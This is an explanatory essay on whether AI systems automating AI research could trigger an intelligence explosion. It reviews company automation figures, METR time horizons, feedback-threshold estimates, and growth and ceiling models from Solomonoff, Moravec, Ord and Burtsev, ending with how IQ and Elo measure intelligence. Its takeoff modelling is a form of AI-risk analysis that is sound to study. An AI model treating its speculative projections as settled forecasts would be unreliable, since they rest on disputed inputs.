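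No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability indirectly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures how long the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate take skilled humans. This "time horizon" has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. By these figures, software progress shrinks the share of work left to humans by about 69% a year. With σ at 0.61, a fall of about 28% a year would be enough.

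| | Capability returns | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 3.45 | 1.07 |
| 95% interval | 0.60 to 8.22 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Share of simulations above 1 | 85% | 56% |

Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations. Both were above 1 in 49%, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. The ranking is more certain than either number. Even if σ were zero, his central figures would put capability returns at about 1.35, still above his estimate for efficiency returns. Lowering efficiency returns by just 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

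The capability estimate assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. But choosing a research direction might take a person an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a month of programming. If many of the remaining tasks are like this, the human share will shrink more slowly than the time horizon suggests, and capability could be the tighter limit after all.

Tadepalli also leaves out compute for experiments, so if the lower of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is right, progress could stall even with both returns above 1. But his model may also underestimate progress, because he counts AI with better research judgement than any human only as more efficient labour, and such AI might find improvements that no amount of ordinary labour would.

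## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems, so the feedback loop already exists in a weak form. Most of the evidence about its strength comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops the GPT models. Their figures mainly describe how much work AI does. An intelligence explosion depends on how much that work speeds up progress, which is harder to measure.

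### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the first three measures in this table. The company added the fourth, its R&D Automation Index, in September.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Company records |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much (second quarter of 2026) | Company records |
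| Staff output compared with having no AI | – | About 4 times (March 2026) | Poll of 130 research staff |
| AI R&D that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Ratings of internal work records |

The first measure counts lines of code that Anthropic has accepted into its main codebase. The count may be slightly too low, because the company can't trace every line and other software automatically generated some of the untraced code. But the measure weights every line equally, so a thousand routine lines count a thousand times as much as one line that rescues a training run.

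Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, modeled what the rise implies for research output. In all his models, the gain from coding agents is more than twofold if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. Others at METR disagree with him. The assumption about conciseness matters a lot, because if Claude uses twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, an eightfold rise in lines is only a fourfold rise in work done.

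The fourfold figure is the median answer of staff who compared working with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, to working without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses one of Anthropic's risk reports, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an experiment from early 2025 in which AI made experienced programmers less productive.

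Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, more than 90% of Anthropic's AI R&D was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents and calls it a prototype. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

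An index with thresholds can also rise suddenly when the underlying change is small. If a quarter of the company's work moved from just below AL4 in February to just above it in August, the index would show the same jump.

### Doing experiments and choosing them

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that real training runs would become 52 times as fast. The results still allow a fair comparison between models, and they show that models have clearly overtaken people on this kind of task.

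Claude has also carried out a whole research project, on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of a known performance gap that it recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week, while a team of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

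The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a bad choice, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the best evidence for acceleration, but don't mention that Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly. In 127 other cases, where the human's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

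In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues left more of the judgement to the agents. They gave them research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected both of the resulting studies. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they fit the pattern in Anthropic's data, where models are much better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which are worth doing.

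OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It used the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

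### Time horizons and the capabilities index

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the best-known measurement from outside the companies. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. (METR recalculated Sonnet 3.7's horizon as one hour in January 2026.) The horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four.

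METR reports only that the task length at which Mythos Preview fails half the time is "at least" 16 hours, and it considers higher values unreliable with its present tasks. To estimate this length, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, one or two results on the longest tasks can shift the estimate by many hours.

The futurist and novelist Naam objects to using the horizon as a guide to real research in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, which favours tidy problems over the messy ones people face at work. Naam compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. Inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could do with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend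 would predict. Four months is a short period, and a company's mix of tasks can change, but this is evidence about the work that would have to speed up for an intelligence explosion to happen.

Even a perfectly measured horizon couldn't show why it was growing, because companies have been adding compute and researchers all the while. The timing of changes in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, is more informative. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Its analysis of September 2026 gives about 14 points a year since September 2024. The speed-up therefore came before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Claude's share of the company's code then went from a few per cent to over 80%, and the index kept rising at about the same rate. (Later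 scores may not be strictly comparable, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announces a new method of calculation from 4 November.)

Anthropic itself reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI.

### How so much automation can bring so little acceleration

Part of the explanation is that writing code was never most of the cost of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Faster coding doesn't speed up the experiments. It can also create new bottlenecks, and Anthropic says human review of code has become one.

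AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Anthropic hadn't thought it worth that much of anyone's time, so its value to the company was presumably a good deal less than four years of an engineer's salary.

Progress may also come in spurts if AI improves one part of the process but not another. By Amdahl's law, if AI cuts the cost of one of two equally expensive calculations to a hundredth, the total cost of training falls by slightly less than half, and further improvements to that calculation save almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI is likely to help most where people can easily check the results.

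The most important reason is that research effort has to keep growing just to maintain the pace of progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled every year. At that rate, if AI doubled a company's research effort once, the gain would equal about seven and a half months of ordinary growth in effort. If the company then hired more slowly, its progress might not accelerate at all.

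But a steady trend doesn't prove that the feedback loop is weak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI progress, like the one used for epidemics. It compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. When the number is above 1, the effect of each improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. If the effect grew by 10% a cycle and each cycle took three months, it would take almost two years to double, and noisy data could easily hide the growth at first. The paper also shows that progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because of growing investment.

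### How strong the loop would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how close the loop is to self-sustaining acceleration, which needs no growth in outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

r × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. In the simple model of full automation, the last two terms multiply to 1, which leaves the familiar condition that r must exceed 1. As long as people and experiments limit research, their product can be much less than 1.

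They set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort have been growing at about the same rate. The last term comes from the ECI. Across models, doubling training compute is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point (nearer 17% if compounded). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

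The estimate of the actual effect starts from February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the best Claude model of that time. If its users are four times as productive, their productivity has risen by an average of 9% per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

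The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's poll about Mythos Preview and is probably too high. It also describes people's own work, not research as a whole. If research depends on labour only in proportion to labour's one-third share of costs, making researchers four times as productive raises total research effort by about 60%. At 3% a point, the loop would have to be about five times as strong to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam uses his own model and similarly concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong.

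Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the effect from spending. An older study of the trade-off between better models and more computing implies that a one-point gain in ECI is equivalent to having roughly 15% to 30% more AI workers. Multiplying that percentage by the share of the research budget spent on running AI gives the effect on research effort. Even at 30%, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, and no company publishes that share. OpenAI has reported that coding by its own AI took up 100 times as large a share of its research compute in July 2026 as six months earlier, but that growth doesn't show that the share is large, since a share that started at 0.01% would have reached only 1%.

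Two other considerations make the threshold look closer. First, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the first eight points made researchers 1.2 times as productive and the next eight raised that to 4 times, the average would still be 9% a point, but growth over the last eight would be almost exactly at the threshold. Second, the threshold is very sensitive to r. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate, instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7% a point, below the observed 9%.

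They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger, and that their model doesn't rule out such acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues also think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The conclusion that the feedback is strengthening is more reliable than any estimate of how far it is from the threshold, because that estimate changes a lot with one disputed growth rate. A company could settle much of this by publishing its efficiency gains, how it divides its research budget, and the share of its technical advances that came from AI.

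### The reports of November 2026

METR has since examined Anthropic's research from inside the company, and its report is the strongest evidence so far that AI has sped up AI progress. As quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR found that progress at Anthropic accelerated in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%".

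Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports that, around the same time, Anthropic acknowledged it might now be progressing twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. If so, its September finding is already out of date. Woodhouse argues that the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace to only 1.8 times the old rate. Even a full doubling might not be followed by further acceleration.

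The report relies on private data and on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, which differs from Epoch's. According to a Noahpinion article, outsiders therefore have to guess how much of the report to believe. The article also summarizes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

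Several forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner because of METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thinks they are right to update, but should have done so months ago based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed. That criticism is fair for forecasters who trusted the companies' accounts of themselves, but for those who didn't, a report by outside evaluators is new evidence, even if the evaluators can't publish the data behind it.

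### What researchers inside and outside the companies think

AI researchers' opinions of the loop depend partly on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The interviewers had invited 182 people, found through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations. A single researcher identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted the answers into categories.

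Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Anthropic's data from the following year fit that expectation.

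Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. Several things could explain the difference. Company researchers have seen the progress first-hand, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies, and the companies have a reason to impress investors. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that colleagues who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Few people were interviewed and 157 of those invited did not take part, so the interviews are better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how many hold each view.

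The interviewers also asked what evidence would change people's minds. One company researcher proposed watching for AI that could do 40-hour tasks, and guessed that this might take another five doublings of the time horizon. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview could beat people who had up to 40 hours to work on some optimization problems. Another interviewee suggested waiting until AI made researchers ten times as productive. That spring, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive.

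## How fast an explosion could go and where it would stop

If the feedback inside AI companies becomes strong enough to sustain itself, the speed of progress will depend on how much each improvement contributes to the next and how long each one takes. Many models leave out the time each improvement takes, which is partly why their equations can reach infinity by a definite date. Hardly anyone who uses these models expects that to happen.

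### Growth that reaches infinity

When AI systems do all AI research on fixed hardware, progress follows the equation derived earlier:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is software quality, k sets the initial speed, and p is 1 + λ − β. If p is 0, A grows linearly. If p is between 0 and 1, A gains more every year but its percentage growth falls. If p is 1, A grows exponentially. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rises as A does. In every row of this table, A starts at 1 and at first grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year.

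| p | Years until A is 1,000 | Years until A is 1 million | Years until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999,999 | Never |
| 0.5 | 61 | 1,998 | Never |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | Never |
| 1.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.94 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed that A eventually becomes infinite for any p above 1, but takes longer to do so the closer p is to 1. With p at 1.01, A would take 100 years to become infinite, and it would reach 1,000 only about three months sooner than under exponential growth.

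The best-known example of such growth goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In a version that Ord simplifies, AI systems take over the research that keeps computers getting faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, and because each doubling also speeds up the AI researchers, the doublings then follow the same series as Chalmers's machines:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

This series corresponds to a p of 2, which assumes that research never gets harder. Dropping that assumption makes little difference here. In the history of chips, each doubling of density took about 15% more research effort than the one before. At that rate, each doubling would take 57% as long as the last, rather than 50%, and the series would add up to 4.7 years rather than 4.

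Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) also accounts for money. In its equations, the growing community of human and artificial computer scientists makes computing cheaper, so a fixed yearly budget buys more artificial ones. If a year's budget can at first buy machines equal to the whole human community, the community becomes infinite after about four and a half years. Cutting that budget by 90% delays this to about 11 years, and cutting it by 99% delays it only to about 21 and a half, because cheaper computing makes up for most of the missing money.

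Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he predicted a scientific community "100 times as large" instead. He compared the effect to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and the rest of a century's discoveries in one year.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) starts with a model in which each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. In this model, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. Moravec called the first assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and tried weaker ones. Knowledge still became infinite in a finite time when computing power grew as the square of knowledge, but it grew exponentially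 when computing power was proportional to knowledge.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that models with increasing returns generally produce infinities, so another such model is not much evidence about the world. He added that few people, if any, consider infinite progress plausible, but he didn't think an infinity made a model useless. Equations for gravity also give infinite values in some places, and physicists still use them elsewhere.

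In Ord's version of the example, the tenth doubling would take less than a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes. Nobody can design, make and install new computers in two minutes, so the model must fail before then. It could still be accurate for the first several doublings, and a model that fits for only four years could cover a very large range of abilities.

### Faster than exponential but always finite

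If p is above 1 in the growth equation, A becomes infinite at some date, but a growth rate can keep rising without this happening. In the earlier example of monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% and so on, the total is about 310 times its starting value after twelve months and about 81 million times after two years. It eventually overtakes every exponential, but it is finite at every date because it is the starting value multiplied by a finite number of monthly growth factors, such as 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.3 × … × 2.2 after a year.

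For singular growth, the rate has to rise much faster than in the 10%, 20%, 30% pattern, where it goes up by ten points each month no matter how large the total has become. If the rate started at 10% a month and rose in proportion to the total, the total would become infinite after ten months.

Ord gives a general test for continuous growth. If A grows at the speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times from the starting value A₀ gives

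time to infinity = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

This sum is finite for f(A) = A² but infinite for f(A) = A log A, although growth in the second case is still super-exponential. Ord suggests that the second formula could apply if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's output rose with the logarithm of their number. He considers this a narrow possibility, because duplicated work or increasingly difficult research could easily make growth slower than the formula implies.

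Measurements can't settle whether a process passes this test, because the test depends on f(A) all the way to infinity. Two processes can match at every level of A observed so far and differ at higher levels. Ord still counts strong returns over the observed range as some evidence for an explosion.

### Why the length of each round matters

In practice, AI research advances in steps rather than continuously. When a model helps design its successor, the successor brings no benefit until it is ready. Ord calls this delay the generation time, by analogy with populations and epidemics.

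If every round takes at least some minimum time, A can never become infinite in a finite time, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount, however large. Suppose a round takes three months and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after fifteen months, 3,263,442. Under the equivalent continuous equation, A would become infinite after three months, when in this example it has only doubled.

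Rounds could also get shorter. Ord proves a theorem for this case, in which Tₙ is the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ is the gain it brings. A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

Σ Tₙ is finite and Σ ΔAₙ is infinite

Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up without limit. Even enormous gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

Ord illustrates this with two extreme processes. In one, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits. Yet A never becomes infinite at a finite date, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so infinitely many rounds would take for ever. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. All these rounds together take about 101 units of time, and their gains add up without limit, so A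 becomes infinite at a finite date and the growth is singular.

The singular process is much less alarming than the other. Its first million rounds take about 13 units of time and raise A by only about 14, whereas the other process raises A past 2,000 in three rounds. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it would be. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows that a model must assume endlessly shrinking rounds to get an infinite result.

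Generation times differ enormously between parts of AI development. The figures for training, chip production and factories come from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill. The first and last figures are Ord's.

| What AI improves | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| The software around a model, such as its tools and instructions | Seconds |
| A new leading model, trained from scratch | About three months |
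| The stock of chips, by making as many as the world already has | About a year |
| The number of chip factories | Years |
| Chip-making methods, such as a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits | Decades |

The quickest loops are unlikely to sustain an explosion on their own. A model could rewrite its own instructions thousands of times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. Slower loops could speed up if AI systems made their successors faster to train, a possibility Eth and Davidson considered. Ord expects all such speedups to reach a limit, because every kind of improvement probably takes some minimum time.

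Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for training. Doubling time, the more familiar measure, would not be a substitute because it can be much shorter. In the example with three-month rounds, A doubles almost eleven times during the fifth round, about once every eight days on average, but the company still needs three months to produce each new system.

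### Delays and lost improvements

Some improvements never reach the next system at all. An AI researcher's idea may fail a test, wait for a human reviewer or not work in a larger model. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev includes these losses in his reproduction number for AI progress:

reproduction number = share of gains that survives × strength of feedback ÷ rate at which research gets harder

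Suppose the feedback would be 1.6 times as strong as the rising difficulty if no gains were lost. If 80% of the gains survive, the ratio is 1.28, above the threshold of 1. If reviewers can't keep up and only half survive, it is 0.8. A company could therefore cross the threshold by getting better at testing and adopting its AI's ideas, without a more capable AI.

The delay limits how quickly the effects can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most half every six months, or 2.25-fold in a year. In the simplest version of the model, more money and staff speed up progress but can't raise that limit or change the reproduction number.

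Improvements can also spread between companies. If a gain at one company produces 0.8 of a similar gain there in the next cycle and 0.3 at a rival, and the rival's gains spread in the same way, each gain produces 1.1 gains in total. Gains would then grow with each cycle across the industry, even though they would shrink inside either company alone.

Burtsev simulates several strengths of feedback with a six-month delay. His scale of capability has a fixed ceiling. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, halfway to that ceiling and superintelligence 80% of the way.

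| Feedback | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Weak | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Moderate | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match expert surveys and had no data for the strength of the feedback. The pattern is more informative than the dates. Feedback speeds up the step from AGI to superintelligence much more than the step to AGI, because its effects have longer to build up. Even weak feedback, with a reproduction number far below 1, brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years.

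In every run with feedback, the reproduction number eventually falls towards zero because research gets harder as AI nears the ceiling. Burtsev assumed that this ceiling is above superintelligence, so we can't use his model to find out whether AI would get that far.

### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks an explosion might go through four phases. At first, human researchers set the pace and growth is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds of improvement get shorter and growth accelerates. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a faster rate than in the first phase. Finally, AI approaches a ceiling and progress levels off.

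For example, suppose each round makes AI 50% better, the first round takes six months, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before it, down to a minimum of one month.

| Phase | Length of a round | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human-paced | 6 months | 2.25-fold |
| Accelerating | Falls from 6 months to 1 | Rises from 2.25-fold to 130-fold |
| Machine-paced | 1 month | 130-fold |
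| Levelling off | 1 month | Falls towards zero |

The acceleration takes 17 rounds, which last a little over four years and make AI about 1,000 times better. Without the one-month minimum, infinitely many rounds would take exactly five years in total, and A would then be infinite. With the minimum, AI improves another thousandfold in the year and a half after the acceleration. An observer during the acceleration couldn't tell from the growth figures alone which of the two would happen.

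Ord's sequence depends on each round bringing the same percentage gain. If the gains shrank, as they would if research got harder quickly enough, the machine-paced phase would slow down from the start. If they grew, progress could remain super-exponential. Ord also warns that progress could be dangerous even if the curve kept its shape. If AI made research ten times as fast, society would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

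### Kinds of ceiling

The highest limits on an explosion are physical. Sandberg cites a limit of roughly 10^43 bits on the information that a one-kilogram object a metre across could store. That is about 10^29 times the capacity of a ten-terabyte disk, which holds about 10^14 bits. Storage isn't intelligence, but the comparison shows how distant physical limits can be. Energy is a tighter constraint. Ord points out that our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and that expansion beyond it would be slow.

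Intelligence also has limits that no amount of hardware would remove. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn some facts, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.

The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chip. Each of these limits applies to one type of technology, and a new type can raise it. Solomonoff observed that computing had kept getting cheaper only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. Burtsev similarly expects that a new research paradigm could restart an explosion that had run out of improvements. But a replacement for silicon might take decades to develop, so existing chips could limit a software-driven explosion for a long time.

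A lack of training data could stop progress in some subjects but not others. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing would be enough for progress to continue in subjects where a computer can't score each attempt. An explosion in efficiency could therefore end with AI still worse than people at some kinds of work.

The process might also stall early because of weaknesses in the AI that started it. If that AI is good at improving existing methods but can't invent new ones, its successors may inherit the weakness and stop at the best version of the existing design. Different explosions could therefore end at different levels.

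### Why a ceiling need not be near human level

Proving that machine intelligence has a ceiling doesn't show how high that ceiling is. Aircraft have a maximum speed, for instance, but it is far higher than any bird's. Someone who expects AI to stop near human level needs a reason to think its limits are close to ours. Many limits on human intelligence, such as Good's limit on head size, don't apply to machines in a data centre.

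The best reason to expect a ceiling near human level comes from training data, since a system that learns only by imitating people may have trouble going far beyond the best of them. This could be an obstacle in subjects where answers are hard to check. It isn't a general barrier, because systems that learn from their own scored attempts don't depend on human examples in the same way, and Anthropic's models already speed up training code far more than skilled people do.

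Steady progress, on the other hand, is no evidence that the ceiling is far away. In the standard equation for growth that levels off,

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K)

In a logistic model, the growth rate of AI capability falls steadily to zero as capability approaches a ceiling. When capability is at 1% of the ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only 1%, which no present measurement of AI could detect. If AI began by improving tenfold a year, it would go from 1% to half of the ceiling in about two years, and its growth rate would by then have halved.

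## Whether the distance between two minds can be measured

A ceiling can be "far above" human level only on a scale that measures distances as well as order. The finishing order of a race shows who was faster, but not by how much, which takes a stopwatch. Hardly anyone would dispute the order in drawings that line up minds from a mouse to Einstein, but the spacing is harder to justify because nobody has a way to measure distances between minds in general.

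### What an IQ score measures

An IQ score is a rank within a population, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Test designers set the average at 100 and space the scores so that about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. On this scale, about one person in 740 scores above 145, and about one in 32,000 above 160. A score above 200 would correspond to one person in 76 billion, but only about 8 billion people are alive. An IQ of 1,000 would be a rank in a population larger than anyone could assemble, so giving an AI that score conveys no more than calling it very clever.

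In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) points out that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, since any others would be pointless. Two machines that answered every question correctly would therefore get the same score, even if one could solve far harder problems. The evidence linking test scores to other abilities also comes from studies of people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an AI's excellent result on an IQ test doesn't justify assumptions about what it can do on other tasks.

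### Distances in chess

Chess players do have a kind of stopwatch. Ord explains that the Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and that the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. In terms of ratings, this gives

odds of winning = 10^(lead in points ÷ 400)

Suppose that a chess program gains 50 points a year on an opponent who never improves. Counting a draw as half a win, its results would look like this:

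| Year | Lead in rating | Odds of winning | Expected share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the share of points levels off while the odds multiply. Ord complains that papers contrast "linear" progress in chess with exponential progress in other fields, even though the chess line is straight because of the choice of scale.

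The Elo scale is still much better than a ranking, because its predictions can be tested. If Anna beats Ben at odds of 10 to 1 and Ben beats Carl at 10 to 1, Anna should beat Carl at 100 to 1. As long as such predictions hold, a 400-point lead means the same among beginners as among champions.

The measured distance between two players depends on the contest as well as on the players. If a coin toss decided half of all games, a player with an 800-point Elo lead would win only about 75% of the time, and the lead would shrink to under 200 points. Longer contests widen the gap. A player with a 60% chance of winning each game has about a 98% chance of winning a match of 101 games.

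The scale also has no zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change nothing, so a player rated 2,800 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,400. The AI researcher Yann LeCun co-wrote a paper that calls the former world champion Magnus Carlsen "not objectively good at chess", only good by human standards, according to The Decoder's summary, *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. That is fair as a description of ratings, which compare players with one another and not with perfect play.

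### Intelligence and the logarithm of compute

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. People often take this to mean sharply diminishing returns, since each equal step in intelligence then requires ten times the resources of the last. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that "linearly increasing intelligence" means something only if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of intelligence, which Altman assumes. It raises the same objection to former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's comparison of successive GPT models to a preschooler, an elementary schooler and a smart high schooler. Children go through those stages in a fixed order, but that doesn't make the stages equal steps along one line.

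The objection is correct, and the Epoch Capabilities Index illustrates it. A tenfold increase in training compute goes with a rise of about 15 points on the index, so intelligence measured this way rises with the logarithm of compute, which fits Altman's claim. But anyone could define a new index as 10^(old score ÷ 15). It would rank every model in the same order, yet its scores would rise in direct proportion to compute.

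In a contest, the returns to compute can be defined by how much more compute improves the odds of winning. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 400 Elo points to a chess program. Its odds against a fixed opponent then rise in proportion to compute. If the increase adds only 200 points, the odds rise with the square root of compute, so improving them tenfold takes a hundred times as much compute. If it adds 800 points, the odds rise with the square of compute. The rating grows logarithmically with compute in all three cases, but the odds grow at very different rates.

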